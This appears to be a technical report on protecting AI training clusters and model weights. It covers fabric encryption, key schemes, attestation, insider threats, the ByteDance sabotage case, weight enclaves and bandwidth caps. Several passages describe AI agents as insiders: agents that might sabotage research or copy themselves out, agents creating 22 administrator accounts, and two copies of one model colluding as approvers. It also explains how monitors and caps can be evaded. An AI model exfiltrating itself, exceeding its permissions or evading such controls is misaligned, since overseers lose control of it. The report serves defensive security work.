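*CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) reports that NVIDIA's protection can cover a whole rack of its Vera Rubin NVL72 system but not the InfiniBand or Ethernet traffic between racks. Each rack holds 72 GPUs, so a cluster with 8,192 GPUs would need 114 racks. Gradients would have to travel between those racks and would need separate encryption there.

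Sources disagree about whether NVIDIA's confidential computing encrypts NVLink on the H100. Jain and colleagues say it encrypts NVLink on both Hopper, the generation that includes the H100, and its successor, Blackwell. Gu and colleagues say the H100's multi-GPU mode leaves NVLink unencrypted for performance reasons, and that they expected encryption to arrive with Blackwell. The second account is probably more reliable, since it relies on an NVIDIA presentation about that mode. An operator with Blackwell GPUs should check that encryption is available and turned on in their exact configuration.

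The overhead of encrypting NVLink is also uncertain. In *Part II*, a study of hardware for verifying how developers use AI chips, Petrie and Aarne (2025) estimate that it would take computation equal to about 3% of an H100's computing power, assuming 75 operations per byte and 900 GB of traffic per second. The same method gives about 0.2% for the 50 GB per second that one fabric adapter can send. These estimates cover only arithmetic, not delays or the difficulty of adding the hardware. The latency figure in the table, which Jain and colleagues take from earlier work, is for finished models answering requests and may not apply to training.

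### How many machines share a key?

The simplest arrangement gives every node in a job the same key. It needs little memory and lets nodes start communicating quickly, but an intruder on one node can decrypt any of the job's traffic and forge messages from any other node. A separate key for each pair of nodes limits the intruder to connections that involve the compromised node, but the number of keys grows roughly with the square of the number of nodes if they all communicate.

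Petrie and Aarne propose a compromise in which each sender has its own key. It is part of their design for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG), which would add a secure processor to AI hardware so that developers could prove how they had used it. The developer first declares which nodes may communicate. Each sender's secure processor then creates a random key, encrypts it separately for every approved recipient and sends it to them. With this key, the sender can encrypt a message once and send it to many nodes, which suits AI workloads.

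This design has an acknowledged weakness. A compromised node holds the keys of every node that sends to it, and an intruder could use those keys to read the senders' messages to other nodes or to impersonate the senders.

Suppose all 1,024 nodes in the example cluster belong to one job. The table compares a job in which each node exchanges data with four partners with one in which each node exchanges data with every other node. A flow is traffic in one direction between two nodes.

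| Who communicates | Key for | Keys in the cluster | Keys on one node | Flows those keys can decrypt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four partners per node | The whole job | 1 | 1 | 4,096 |
| Four partners per node | Each sender | 1,024 | 5 | 20 |
| Four partners per node | Each pair | 2,048 | 4 | 8 |
| All nodes | The whole job | 1 | 1 | 1,047,552 |
| All nodes | Each sender | 1,024 | 1,024 | 1,047,552 |
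| All nodes | Each pair | 523,776 | 1,023 | 2,046 |

Giving each sender its own key works almost as well as pairwise keys when nodes have few partners. When every node communicates with every other, per-sender keys limit an intruder no more than a single key for the whole job does. They are therefore poorly suited to a mixture-of-experts model whose experts are spread across the whole cluster.

The last column overstates how much an intruder could read in practice. Switches normally deliver a packet only to its destination, so the intruder would also need to control a switch or tap a cable to collect other nodes' traffic. Forgery is easier because the intruder only has to send packets under a false address. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each sender could occasionally sign a summary of its recent messages with a private key that no other node has. This would expose forged messages, but a node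 might already have used false gradients by the time it checked the next signature. Signatures also don't stop an intruder from reading messages.

Pairwise keys may be more practical than the total of 523,776 suggests, because no machine has to hold them all. Even if every adapter needed a separate 32-byte key for each of the 8,184 adapters on other nodes, the keys would take about 262 KB, roughly an eighth of the 2 MB that Wang and colleagues reported for connection state on a ConnectX-6. That space is tight because the adapter needs it for other things, but most jobs have far fewer connections. A developer protecting a valuable model should probably start with pairwise keys and share them more widely only if tests show a serious loss of speed.

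### When a compromised node has valid keys

Even with perfect pairwise keys, an intruder can do everything the compromised node is allowed to do. Keeping the keys inside the adapter helps a little, because the intruder can't copy them and use them elsewhere. But the intruder can still send requests through the adapter, which will encrypt and authenticate them as usual.

Attestation can keep out a node that starts with altered firmware or an unapproved operating system. It may not detect an intruder who exploits a flaw in approved software after the node starts. It also won't help if the operator has approved an image that contains a poisoned library, since the measurements will match. Repeating the check during the job would catch some changes, but only in the software it measures.

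Attestation is also harder for a whole cluster than for one machine. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, list several open problems, including how to combine checks on different kinds of devices and how to admit replacement hardware securely. Clusters replace hardware often, so a slow or unreliable process would put pressure on staff to make exceptions. O'Gara and colleagues also warn that a few compromised devices could relay data between clusters that are supposed to be separate. This could happen even if every connection were correctly encrypted.

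Short-lived keys limit how long a thief can use a stolen key. Google's adapter suggests that frequent key changes are practical, but changing keys doesn't remove an intruder who is still on the node, because the node receives each new key. Key changes are also slow compared with how fast the fabric moves data. If keys lasted an hour, one adapter could in principle transfer the 1 TB example model 180 times before the next change.

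Pairwise keys are more useful once defenders suspect a node, because the node's partners can delete the keys they share with it. If the whole job shares one key, the other 1,023 nodes all need a new one before the operator can be sure of excluding the suspect node.

Narrow memory permissions limit what the intruder can do while still on the node. A worker can expose only the buffer it needs for the current exchange, let its partner write but not read, and withdraw access afterwards. In the earlier example, a job divided its model into eight stages and each node held 125 GB. If the nodes exposed only the intermediate results that passed between them, an intruder on one node would have that node's eighth of the model but couldn't read the other seven over the fabric. This would slow the job somewhat, because the communication library would need to register memory more often or copy data through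 small buffers.

This works only if the job can run without giving each node the whole model, so it wouldn't protect a fully sharded job. How developers divide the model may therefore matter more than the strength of the encryption.

Another possibility is to make copied memory harder to interpret. Jain and colleagues' CloakLM changes the order of a model's layers in a GPU's memory and scatters their contents across physical pages. The software running the model keeps a map of where everything is. CloakLM also adds traffic to the PCIe link to slow down anyone copying data over it.

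The researchers tested CloakLM on GPUs running trained models. In about eight hours, they could rebuild up to 11 GB of a model from a memory dump without CloakLM, but not even 64 MB with it. Rearranging the memory took 1.6 to 3 seconds and had no measurable effect on the speed of each step afterwards. They also tested an attack that intercepts PCIe traffic, but emulated it in software because the real attack needs special hardware.

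These results apply to an attacker who obtains raw memory from outside the host. Jain and colleagues trust the host, including its operating system and drivers, and acknowledge that an attacker who can read the map could defeat the system. CloakLM therefore doesn't protect against an intruder with root on the node. A peer with a valid remote key might also avoid much of the scrambling, because RDMA requests normally use virtual addresses, where the data within each layer is still in order. CloakLM doesn't cover training, and its developers aim to make theft harder, not impossible. Someone might also find a faster way to reassemble the pieces than the method they tried.

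### What encryption hides from defenders

Encryption also hides the contents of traffic from the cluster's defenders. If it covers the RDMA headers, a switch can no longer log which memory a request targets or whether it is a read or a write. *Bedrock* needs those details to recognise a machine trying many remote keys. A rule on a separate network card that allows writes but blocks reads would fail for the same reason, unless the card could decrypt the packets.

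Defenders could still monitor some encrypted traffic, because switches need addresses to deliver packets. Flow records would show which nodes communicated, when, and how much data they exchanged. Defenders could compare these records with the scheduler's list of jobs and do much of the monitoring that Guo and Tomlinson recommend, which includes tracking patterns of communication between processes. Losing sight of packet contents would also matter less because model parameters and gradients are hard to tell apart even without encryption.

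An adapter that handles the encryption can also inspect data before it leaves the node or after it arrives. Heer and colleagues built a small machine-learning model into their adapter that checks incoming data for malicious programs without slowing the traffic. It detected 97.8% of packets that contained only such programs, and 89.4% of programs embedded in larger messages. But they trained it to distinguish malware from files such as images, text and spreadsheets, so it would probably not recognise a stolen model. The adapter also needs access to unencrypted data to inspect it, and an intruder who took over the adapter would gain the same access.

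The same problem affects switches that help with training. NVIDIA's SHARP lets switches add up gradients as they pass through the network, which reduces traffic but requires the switches to read the gradients. In Petrie and Aarne's design, such a switch would have to decrypt the gradients, add them up and encrypt the result, so it would need the same secure hardware as the nodes. An operator who uses SHARP has to protect the switches as carefully as the nodes, because a compromised switch could read or change the gradients of every node that sends data through it.

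## Which limits still hold against an insider?

Encryption, attestation and narrow permissions refuse requests from machines or accounts that aren't entitled to make them, but an insider may be entitled. The limits that still hold are mostly ones that no single person can lift, such as a second approval, logs kept by someone else, and a physical cap on how fast data can leave. They protect a model against theft fairly well, but do much less to protect a training run against sabotage.

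### What an insider starts with

An insider has a valid account and already knows what an intruder would have to find out, including how the cluster is laid out and what security staff are used to seeing, such as routine large transfers. If a researcher copies a checkpoint that their own job is allowed to load, comparing traffic with the scheduler's list of jobs will show nothing wrong.

An insider who runs the logging server may also be able to delete the record of what they did, or turn off a log for what looks like a technical reason.

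Guo and Tomlinson count AI agents as insiders because the agents act autonomously. That autonomy means a harmful action can come from a valid account that nobody has stolen. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) take a similar view in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft standard for protecting AI developers against the most capable states. They treat models that might sabotage research or copy themselves out of the cluster as a distinct insider threat. They expect defences against states to help here too, but leave measures specific to AI to a later version.

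An operator can't interview an agent's former colleagues or deter it with the threat of prosecution, the way an employer can with an employee. Many copies of an agent can also act at once. But the operator can record every command an agent gives and suspend it at any moment.

### Five kinds of insider

The table gives typical permissions, inferred from the systems each role works with. A particular cluster may be stricter.

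| Insider | Usual reach | Record they leave | Approval that would limit them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | Their team's code, jobs, data and often checkpoints | Job logs, file access and code history | A reviewer for changes to shared code; a custodian of the model for copies of a checkpoint |
| Cluster administrator | Root on the nodes, the scheduler and every user's files | Logins and commands, which they may be able to alter | A second administrator for new privileged accounts and for exports |
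| Fabric administrator | Partitions, switch settings and perhaps copies of unencrypted traffic | Configuration changes on the subnet manager | Someone outside the network team for changes to partitions |
| Data-centre technician | Servers, drives, cables and management ports | Door records and work orders, but little on the computers | A second person in the room |
| AI agent | Whatever its accounts and sandbox allow | Commands and job logs, if they are stored beyond its reach | A person, for critical actions |

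The cluster administrator has the widest reach and the most control over the evidence, so a developer should probably limit that role first. The technician is the hardest to track through computer logs. Thiergart and colleagues would require a constant escort for everyone in the protected area who lacks the highest internal clearance, including suppliers' engineers. They would also require two people with that clearance to be present at all times.

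### The ByteDance case

The best-known public case of an insider damaging AI training involves ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner. On 19 October 2024 it confirmed that it had dismissed an intern that August for maliciously interfering with a model's training. According to the BBC's *TikTok owner sacks intern for sabotaging AI project*, the company said the intern worked in advertising technology and had no experience with its AI Lab. It also said the interference had not affected its commercial services or its large language models.

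The statement followed a weekend of rumours on Chinese social media. Fortune (2024) reported posts claiming that a trainee had injected code and altered parameters on a group of GPU computers. ByteDance denied that the incident had disrupted thousands of GPUs or caused more than $10 million of damage. Computing's *ByteDance fires intern for sabotage of AI project* reports that the company called a figure of 8,000 GPUs inaccurate, and Fox Business' *Social media giant parent fires intern for 'maliciously' interfering with AI project* reports that it called a loss of "tens of millions of dollars" seriously exaggerated.

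ByteDance sued the intern in November. TechNode (2024) reported that a Beijing court would hear the case and that the company sought 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) in damages and a public apology. ByteDance alleged that the intern had tampered with a research project's code in June and July because he was unhappy with how the team shared its resources. The intern repeatedly denied this. These details came from Chinese media, and ByteDance declined to comment on the lawsuit, according to The Star's *ByteDance seeks US$1.1mil damages from intern in AI breach case, report says* (2024).

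ByteDance had an interest in making the damage look small, but because it was suing for damages, it also had an interest in making it look large, and it still asked for far less than the rumours suggested. Legal experts told the Chinese press that the sum was in line with direct losses such as wasted computing power. At an illustrative price of $2 per accelerator-hour, $1.1 million would pay for 550,000 hours, or about 67 hours of the whole example cluster. So even the lower figure could be a serious loss.

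If the allegations are true, the intern changed code that he could already edit, for up to two months, and needed no stolen credential or network flaw to do it. No data had to leave the cluster, so a cap on outgoing data would have made no difference.

### Approvals that one person can't give

Thiergart and colleagues would require two people to authorise any sensitive operation on a protected model or its keys. If the operation involves the model's weights (its parameters), one of the two must be a specially vetted custodian.

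As an invented example, suppose 20 administrators can each export a checkpoint alone, and each has a 1% chance of being dishonest or having a compromised account. The chance that at least one of them could steal the model is then about 18%. If every export needs two administrators, theft requires at least two who are dishonest or compromised, and the chance of that is about 1.7%.

That calculation assumes that the risks are independent and that an honest approver always notices a bad request, and neither is quite true. One phishing campaign might compromise several accounts, and a busy colleague may approve whatever arrives. Rotating the approvers makes collusion harder but doesn't make them read requests more carefully. Two copies of the same AI model would be a particularly poor pair of approvers, because whatever leads one to approve a harmful request may well lead the other to approve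 it too. Guo and Tomlinson recommend that a person give final approval for critical actions.

If a program enforces a two-person rule by checking for two approvals, an administrator with root on that program's server may be able to bypass the check. Encrypting the checkpoint and splitting the key between two people is stronger, because neither part works alone. This protects the stored file but not the copy in the accelerators' memory during training, which has to be readable for weeks at a time.

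In July 2026, agents created 22 administrator accounts at OpenAI. A rule requiring a person to approve each new administrator would have stopped them at that step, provided they couldn't also change the rule.

### Logs in someone else's hands

Separate custody means each machine immediately sends its logs to a server that the cluster's administrators can't alter. A different team runs that server, which accepts new entries but no deletions. An administrator can still stop a machine from reporting, but the gap will be visible to people the administrator doesn't control.

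Having a second team review the logs mainly deters insiders who expect to stay. It is less effective against someone who plans to leave the country before anyone reads the logs, or against an agent that has no career to lose. The second team also needs to know what normal administration looks like, because otherwise an insider can explain away almost anything.

### A small enclave for the weights

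Most people who work on a cluster never need to handle the weights directly. Thiergart and colleagues therefore put every system that needs the weights into a Weight Enclave, an isolated part of a larger network that itself has no connection to the outside. Training, fine-tuning and running the protected model take place in the enclave, while other research stays in the larger network.

The enclave runs only software that the developer has tested and signed. Nobody may write and run code interactively there, which removes one of a researcher's easiest ways to misuse valid access. Experiments that AI models devise run outside the enclave, in confined environments with few privileges.

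"Small" describes the enclave's software and the number of people with access more than its number of machines. If one job trains the protected model on all 1,024 nodes of the example cluster, all 1,024 belong in the enclave. An insider who gets malicious code through testing and signing would then run it among the same nodes as before. But the enclave limits how much code and how many people can get that far, and how quickly data can leave.

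### How long would theft take?

The last part of the enclave's defence is a hardware-enforced cap on outgoing data. A software cap is weaker because whoever administers it can raise it. The hardware cap sets a minimum time for moving a file of a given size, even if nobody notices the theft.

The example model takes up 1 TB, or 8 trillion bits. Transferring it takes about 2.2 hours at 1 Gb/s, 9.3 days at 10 Mb/s, and 93 days at 1 Mb/s.

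A thief may not need the whole file:

| What the insider takes | At 1 Gb/s | At 10 Mb/s | At 1 Mb/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole model, 1 TB | 2.2 hours | 9.3 days | 93 days |
| Model rounded to 8 bits per parameter, 500 GB | 1.1 hours | 4.6 days | 46 days |
| Model rounded to 4 bits per parameter, 250 GB | 33 minutes | 2.3 days | 23 days |
| One of eight stages, 125 GB | 17 minutes | 1.2 days | 12 days |
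| Source code, 10 MB | Under 0.1 seconds | 8 seconds | 80 seconds |

Rounding the parameters to 4 bits loses some quality, but a thief might accept that to cut the transfer time to a quarter. A developer who wants 93 days of protection against theft of the 4-bit version needs to cap transfers at 0.25 Mb/s. One stage of the model is much less useful without the others, but stealing it could still matter if several insiders each took a part, or if the thief already had an earlier version and needed only what had changed.

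Even 93 days may be too short to detect a theft, since the attackers in ShadowRay 2.0 may have been active for 14 months before outside researchers noticed them. For stealing the full model to take 14 months, the cap would have to be about 0.22 Mb/s. For the 4-bit version, it would have to be about 54 kb/s, roughly the speed of a dial-up modem. A developer who also counts outgoing bytes and investigates unexplained totals could set a higher cap. At 1 Mb/s, 10 GB of unexplained data would build up in about 22 hours, and by then the thief would have only 1% of the full model.

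The cap has to cover every way out. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a policy report that draws on 21 experts, lists management networks and covert channels among the routes for stolen weights. If the main link allows 1 Mb/s but a forgotten management link allows 1 Gb/s, the theft takes 2.2 hours. A technician could also avoid the cap by carrying out a drive, so the draft standard combines the cap with escorts, guarded doors and encrypted storage media.

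### Making room for legitimate outputs

An enclave also has to send out useful work, so the cap can't be lower than that work requires. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that their approach assumes the weights are much larger than the outputs. They don't specify a limit, leaving it to be set according to the size of the model and the threat.

The number of users a bandwidth cap can serve depends heavily on how outputs are packaged. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) note that services often send each token (a word or part of a word) in its own wrapper, which adds about 200 bytes. If a token itself takes four bytes, a link capped at 1 Mb/s can carry about 610 wrapped tokens per second, or about 31,000 without wrappers. At 50 tokens per second for each user, that would serve about 12 users with wrappers or 625 without.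 Thiergart and colleagues suggest similar savings, such as removing the model's intermediate reasoning and combining results before sending them out.

Risk estimates should use a link's full capacity, not just its spare capacity, because an insider may be able to hold back legitimate outputs. If those outputs fill 90% of a 10 Mb/s link, an insider using only the remaining 1 Mb/s would need 93 days for the theft, but one who held them back could use the full 10 Mb/s and finish in 9.3 days. The insider might also hide stolen data inside outputs that look normal. If inspection kept this to 1% of the link, the theft would take about two and a half years, but unlike the 9.3-day figure, which depends only on the hardware, that estimate depends on how well the inspection works.

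Outputs can also reveal something about the model without containing its weights. Guo and Tomlinson describe distillation, in which someone trains a cheaper imitation of a model on its answers. A cap slows this down, but an insider with ordinary permission to use the model could collect answers for months.

### A record that even the operator can't change

A June 2026 proposal by Cankaya and colleagues addresses an extreme version of the insider problem, in which the operator of the whole data centre may be dishonest. It is meant for future international agreements on AI, where one party would need proof that another was not running undeclared work.

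All traffic between the cluster and the outside would pass through a gateway. The gateway would rewrite the parts of each packet that could hide a message and even out the timing between packets. It would then compute a hash of the contents, a short fingerprint that changes if the data changes, and send the hash to an auditor. The operator would keep the data. Later, the auditor could pick some of the hashes and require the operator to submit the matching data to a separate facility, which would check it against the declared work. The auditor would never see the data directly.

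The auditor can check a random sample instead of every record. If the operator misreported one record in 1,000, a sample of 3,200 would find at least one false record about 96% of the time. But if only one record in a million were false, the same sample would have only about a 0.3% chance of finding one.

A developer could use the same idea against its own staff by giving the hashes to a team outside the cluster. But the hashes would only help establish afterwards what had left the cluster. The proposal also relies on physical monitoring to rule out hidden connections, and on separate rules for data that nobody can check by repeating the computation, such as temperature readings. It is an untested design, and Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small engineering team for a few months.

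### Where three proposals put the boundary

RAND, an American research institute, introduced the five security levels in its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*. The report focuses on the weights, and each higher level corresponds to more capable attackers. Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report, says the top two levels are meant to withstand highly sophisticated attackers, including states. For these levels, the report strongly recommends confidential computing when it is available, which keeps even the people who run the machines from accessing the weights. However, according to NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, a compromised administrator who controls the release of keys would still be a danger.

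RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) puts the boundary around a whole building that only runs finished models. The design divides the building's systems into strictly separate parts and connects some of them with data diodes, which let data pass in only one direction. A diode can stop an outsider from sending commands in through the channel that carries answers out, but it would not by itself stop an insider from sending weights out through that channel. The channel's speed therefore still limits how quickly the weights could leave.

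The RAND report argues that developers could build such centres now with proven technology, but it calls for detailed design and prototypes, so the complete design is still unproven. Fixed software and limited connections make the design unsuitable for most work. The report recommends the centres for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

Thiergart and colleagues' design also has to support training, which involves software changes and far more internal traffic. It has two boundaries, one around the isolated network and a stricter one around the weights. An insider in the enclave would have to get the model past the cap and then out of a network with no outside connection. Research staff can still work fairly freely between the two boundaries.

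### A hard boundary or checks at every node?

A developer could leave the current level of trust within the fabric unchanged and put nearly all the protection at the edge, or it could authenticate and authorise requests at every node.

| | Hard boundary around a trusting cluster | Checks at every node |
|---|---|---|
| Weights stolen by someone entitled to read them | Slows the theft to the speed of the cap | Accepts the request |
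| One team's insider damaging another team's model | Has no effect | Can refuse the request |
| Effect on training speed | Small inside one site, severe between sites | Some delay at each node |
| Main burden | Special buildings, vetted staff and scarce output capacity | Keys, new hardware, changes to software and many more alarms |

The boundary puts less burden on the fabric but a heavy one on almost everyone who works around it. Thiergart and colleagues base their building designs on US government rules for handling intelligence, with shielded walls, no wireless devices and normally no windows. Such buildings take years to plan. Staff need background checks at least every 18 months, and private companies may not be able to check people well enough to keep out a foreign state's agents. A developer would also need a separate way to serve the public, because outsiders can't reach anything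 on the isolated network.

Training across several sites may become impossible. The example model produces about 1 TB of gradients per update, so a cap of 1 Gb/s between sites would allow about 11 exchanges a day. The stricter draft standard doesn't let enclaves connect directly over a network, and larger transfers have to travel on encrypted storage media. Thiergart and colleagues mention delivering gradients this way once a day, but call the idea speculative.

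A developer mainly worried about losing one very valuable model should probably secure the boundary first, because checks at each node can't stop someone who is allowed to read the weights. Those checks are more useful on a cluster where many teams train different models. Inside the enclave, the draft standard requires accelerators to authenticate each other before they exchange data and to encrypt the links between them. It leaves open whether accelerators with all the necessary features will be available in time.

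### What a cap can't protect

Ideas are much smaller than weights. Someone who understands a new training method can explain it in conversation, and the source code takes 80 seconds to copy even at 1 Mb/s. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues conclude in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* that protecting such knowledge from highly capable states could require intensive vetting and restrictions on remote work, travel and communication. Many researchers would refuse to work under those conditions, so a developer has to decide which ideas justify them.

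An insider can commit sabotage without sending any data out, by corrupting training data, deleting checkpoints or making a small code change that wastes weeks of computing. The most direct defence is to have someone else review each change before it runs on a shared job, but this slows research, which depends on trying things quickly. Even the draft standard lets code run outside the enclave without full human review. The ByteDance project was research in an advertising team, so it might well have fallen outside the strictest rules.

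Old checkpoints can limit the damage if the people running the job can't delete them. Saving one copy of the example model per day for 60 days takes 60 TB, which fits on two large drives. These copies would cover the whole period when ByteDance alleges interference, although going back to the first one would mean losing two months of training.

The developer could also repeat a sample of training steps on other nodes and compare the results. This would expose a node that had altered its own calculations but would miss a harmful change in the shared code, because every node would produce the same wrong answer.

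In guidance that the draft standard reproduces, NIST cites evidence that conflicts with colleagues and continuing resentment often precede some insider crimes. The motive ByteDance alleged, anger over the team's resources, fits that description. Monitoring staff for resentment raises privacy problems, and most resentful employees never sabotage anything. Handling complaints about computing time fairly might prevent more harm with fewer drawbacks.
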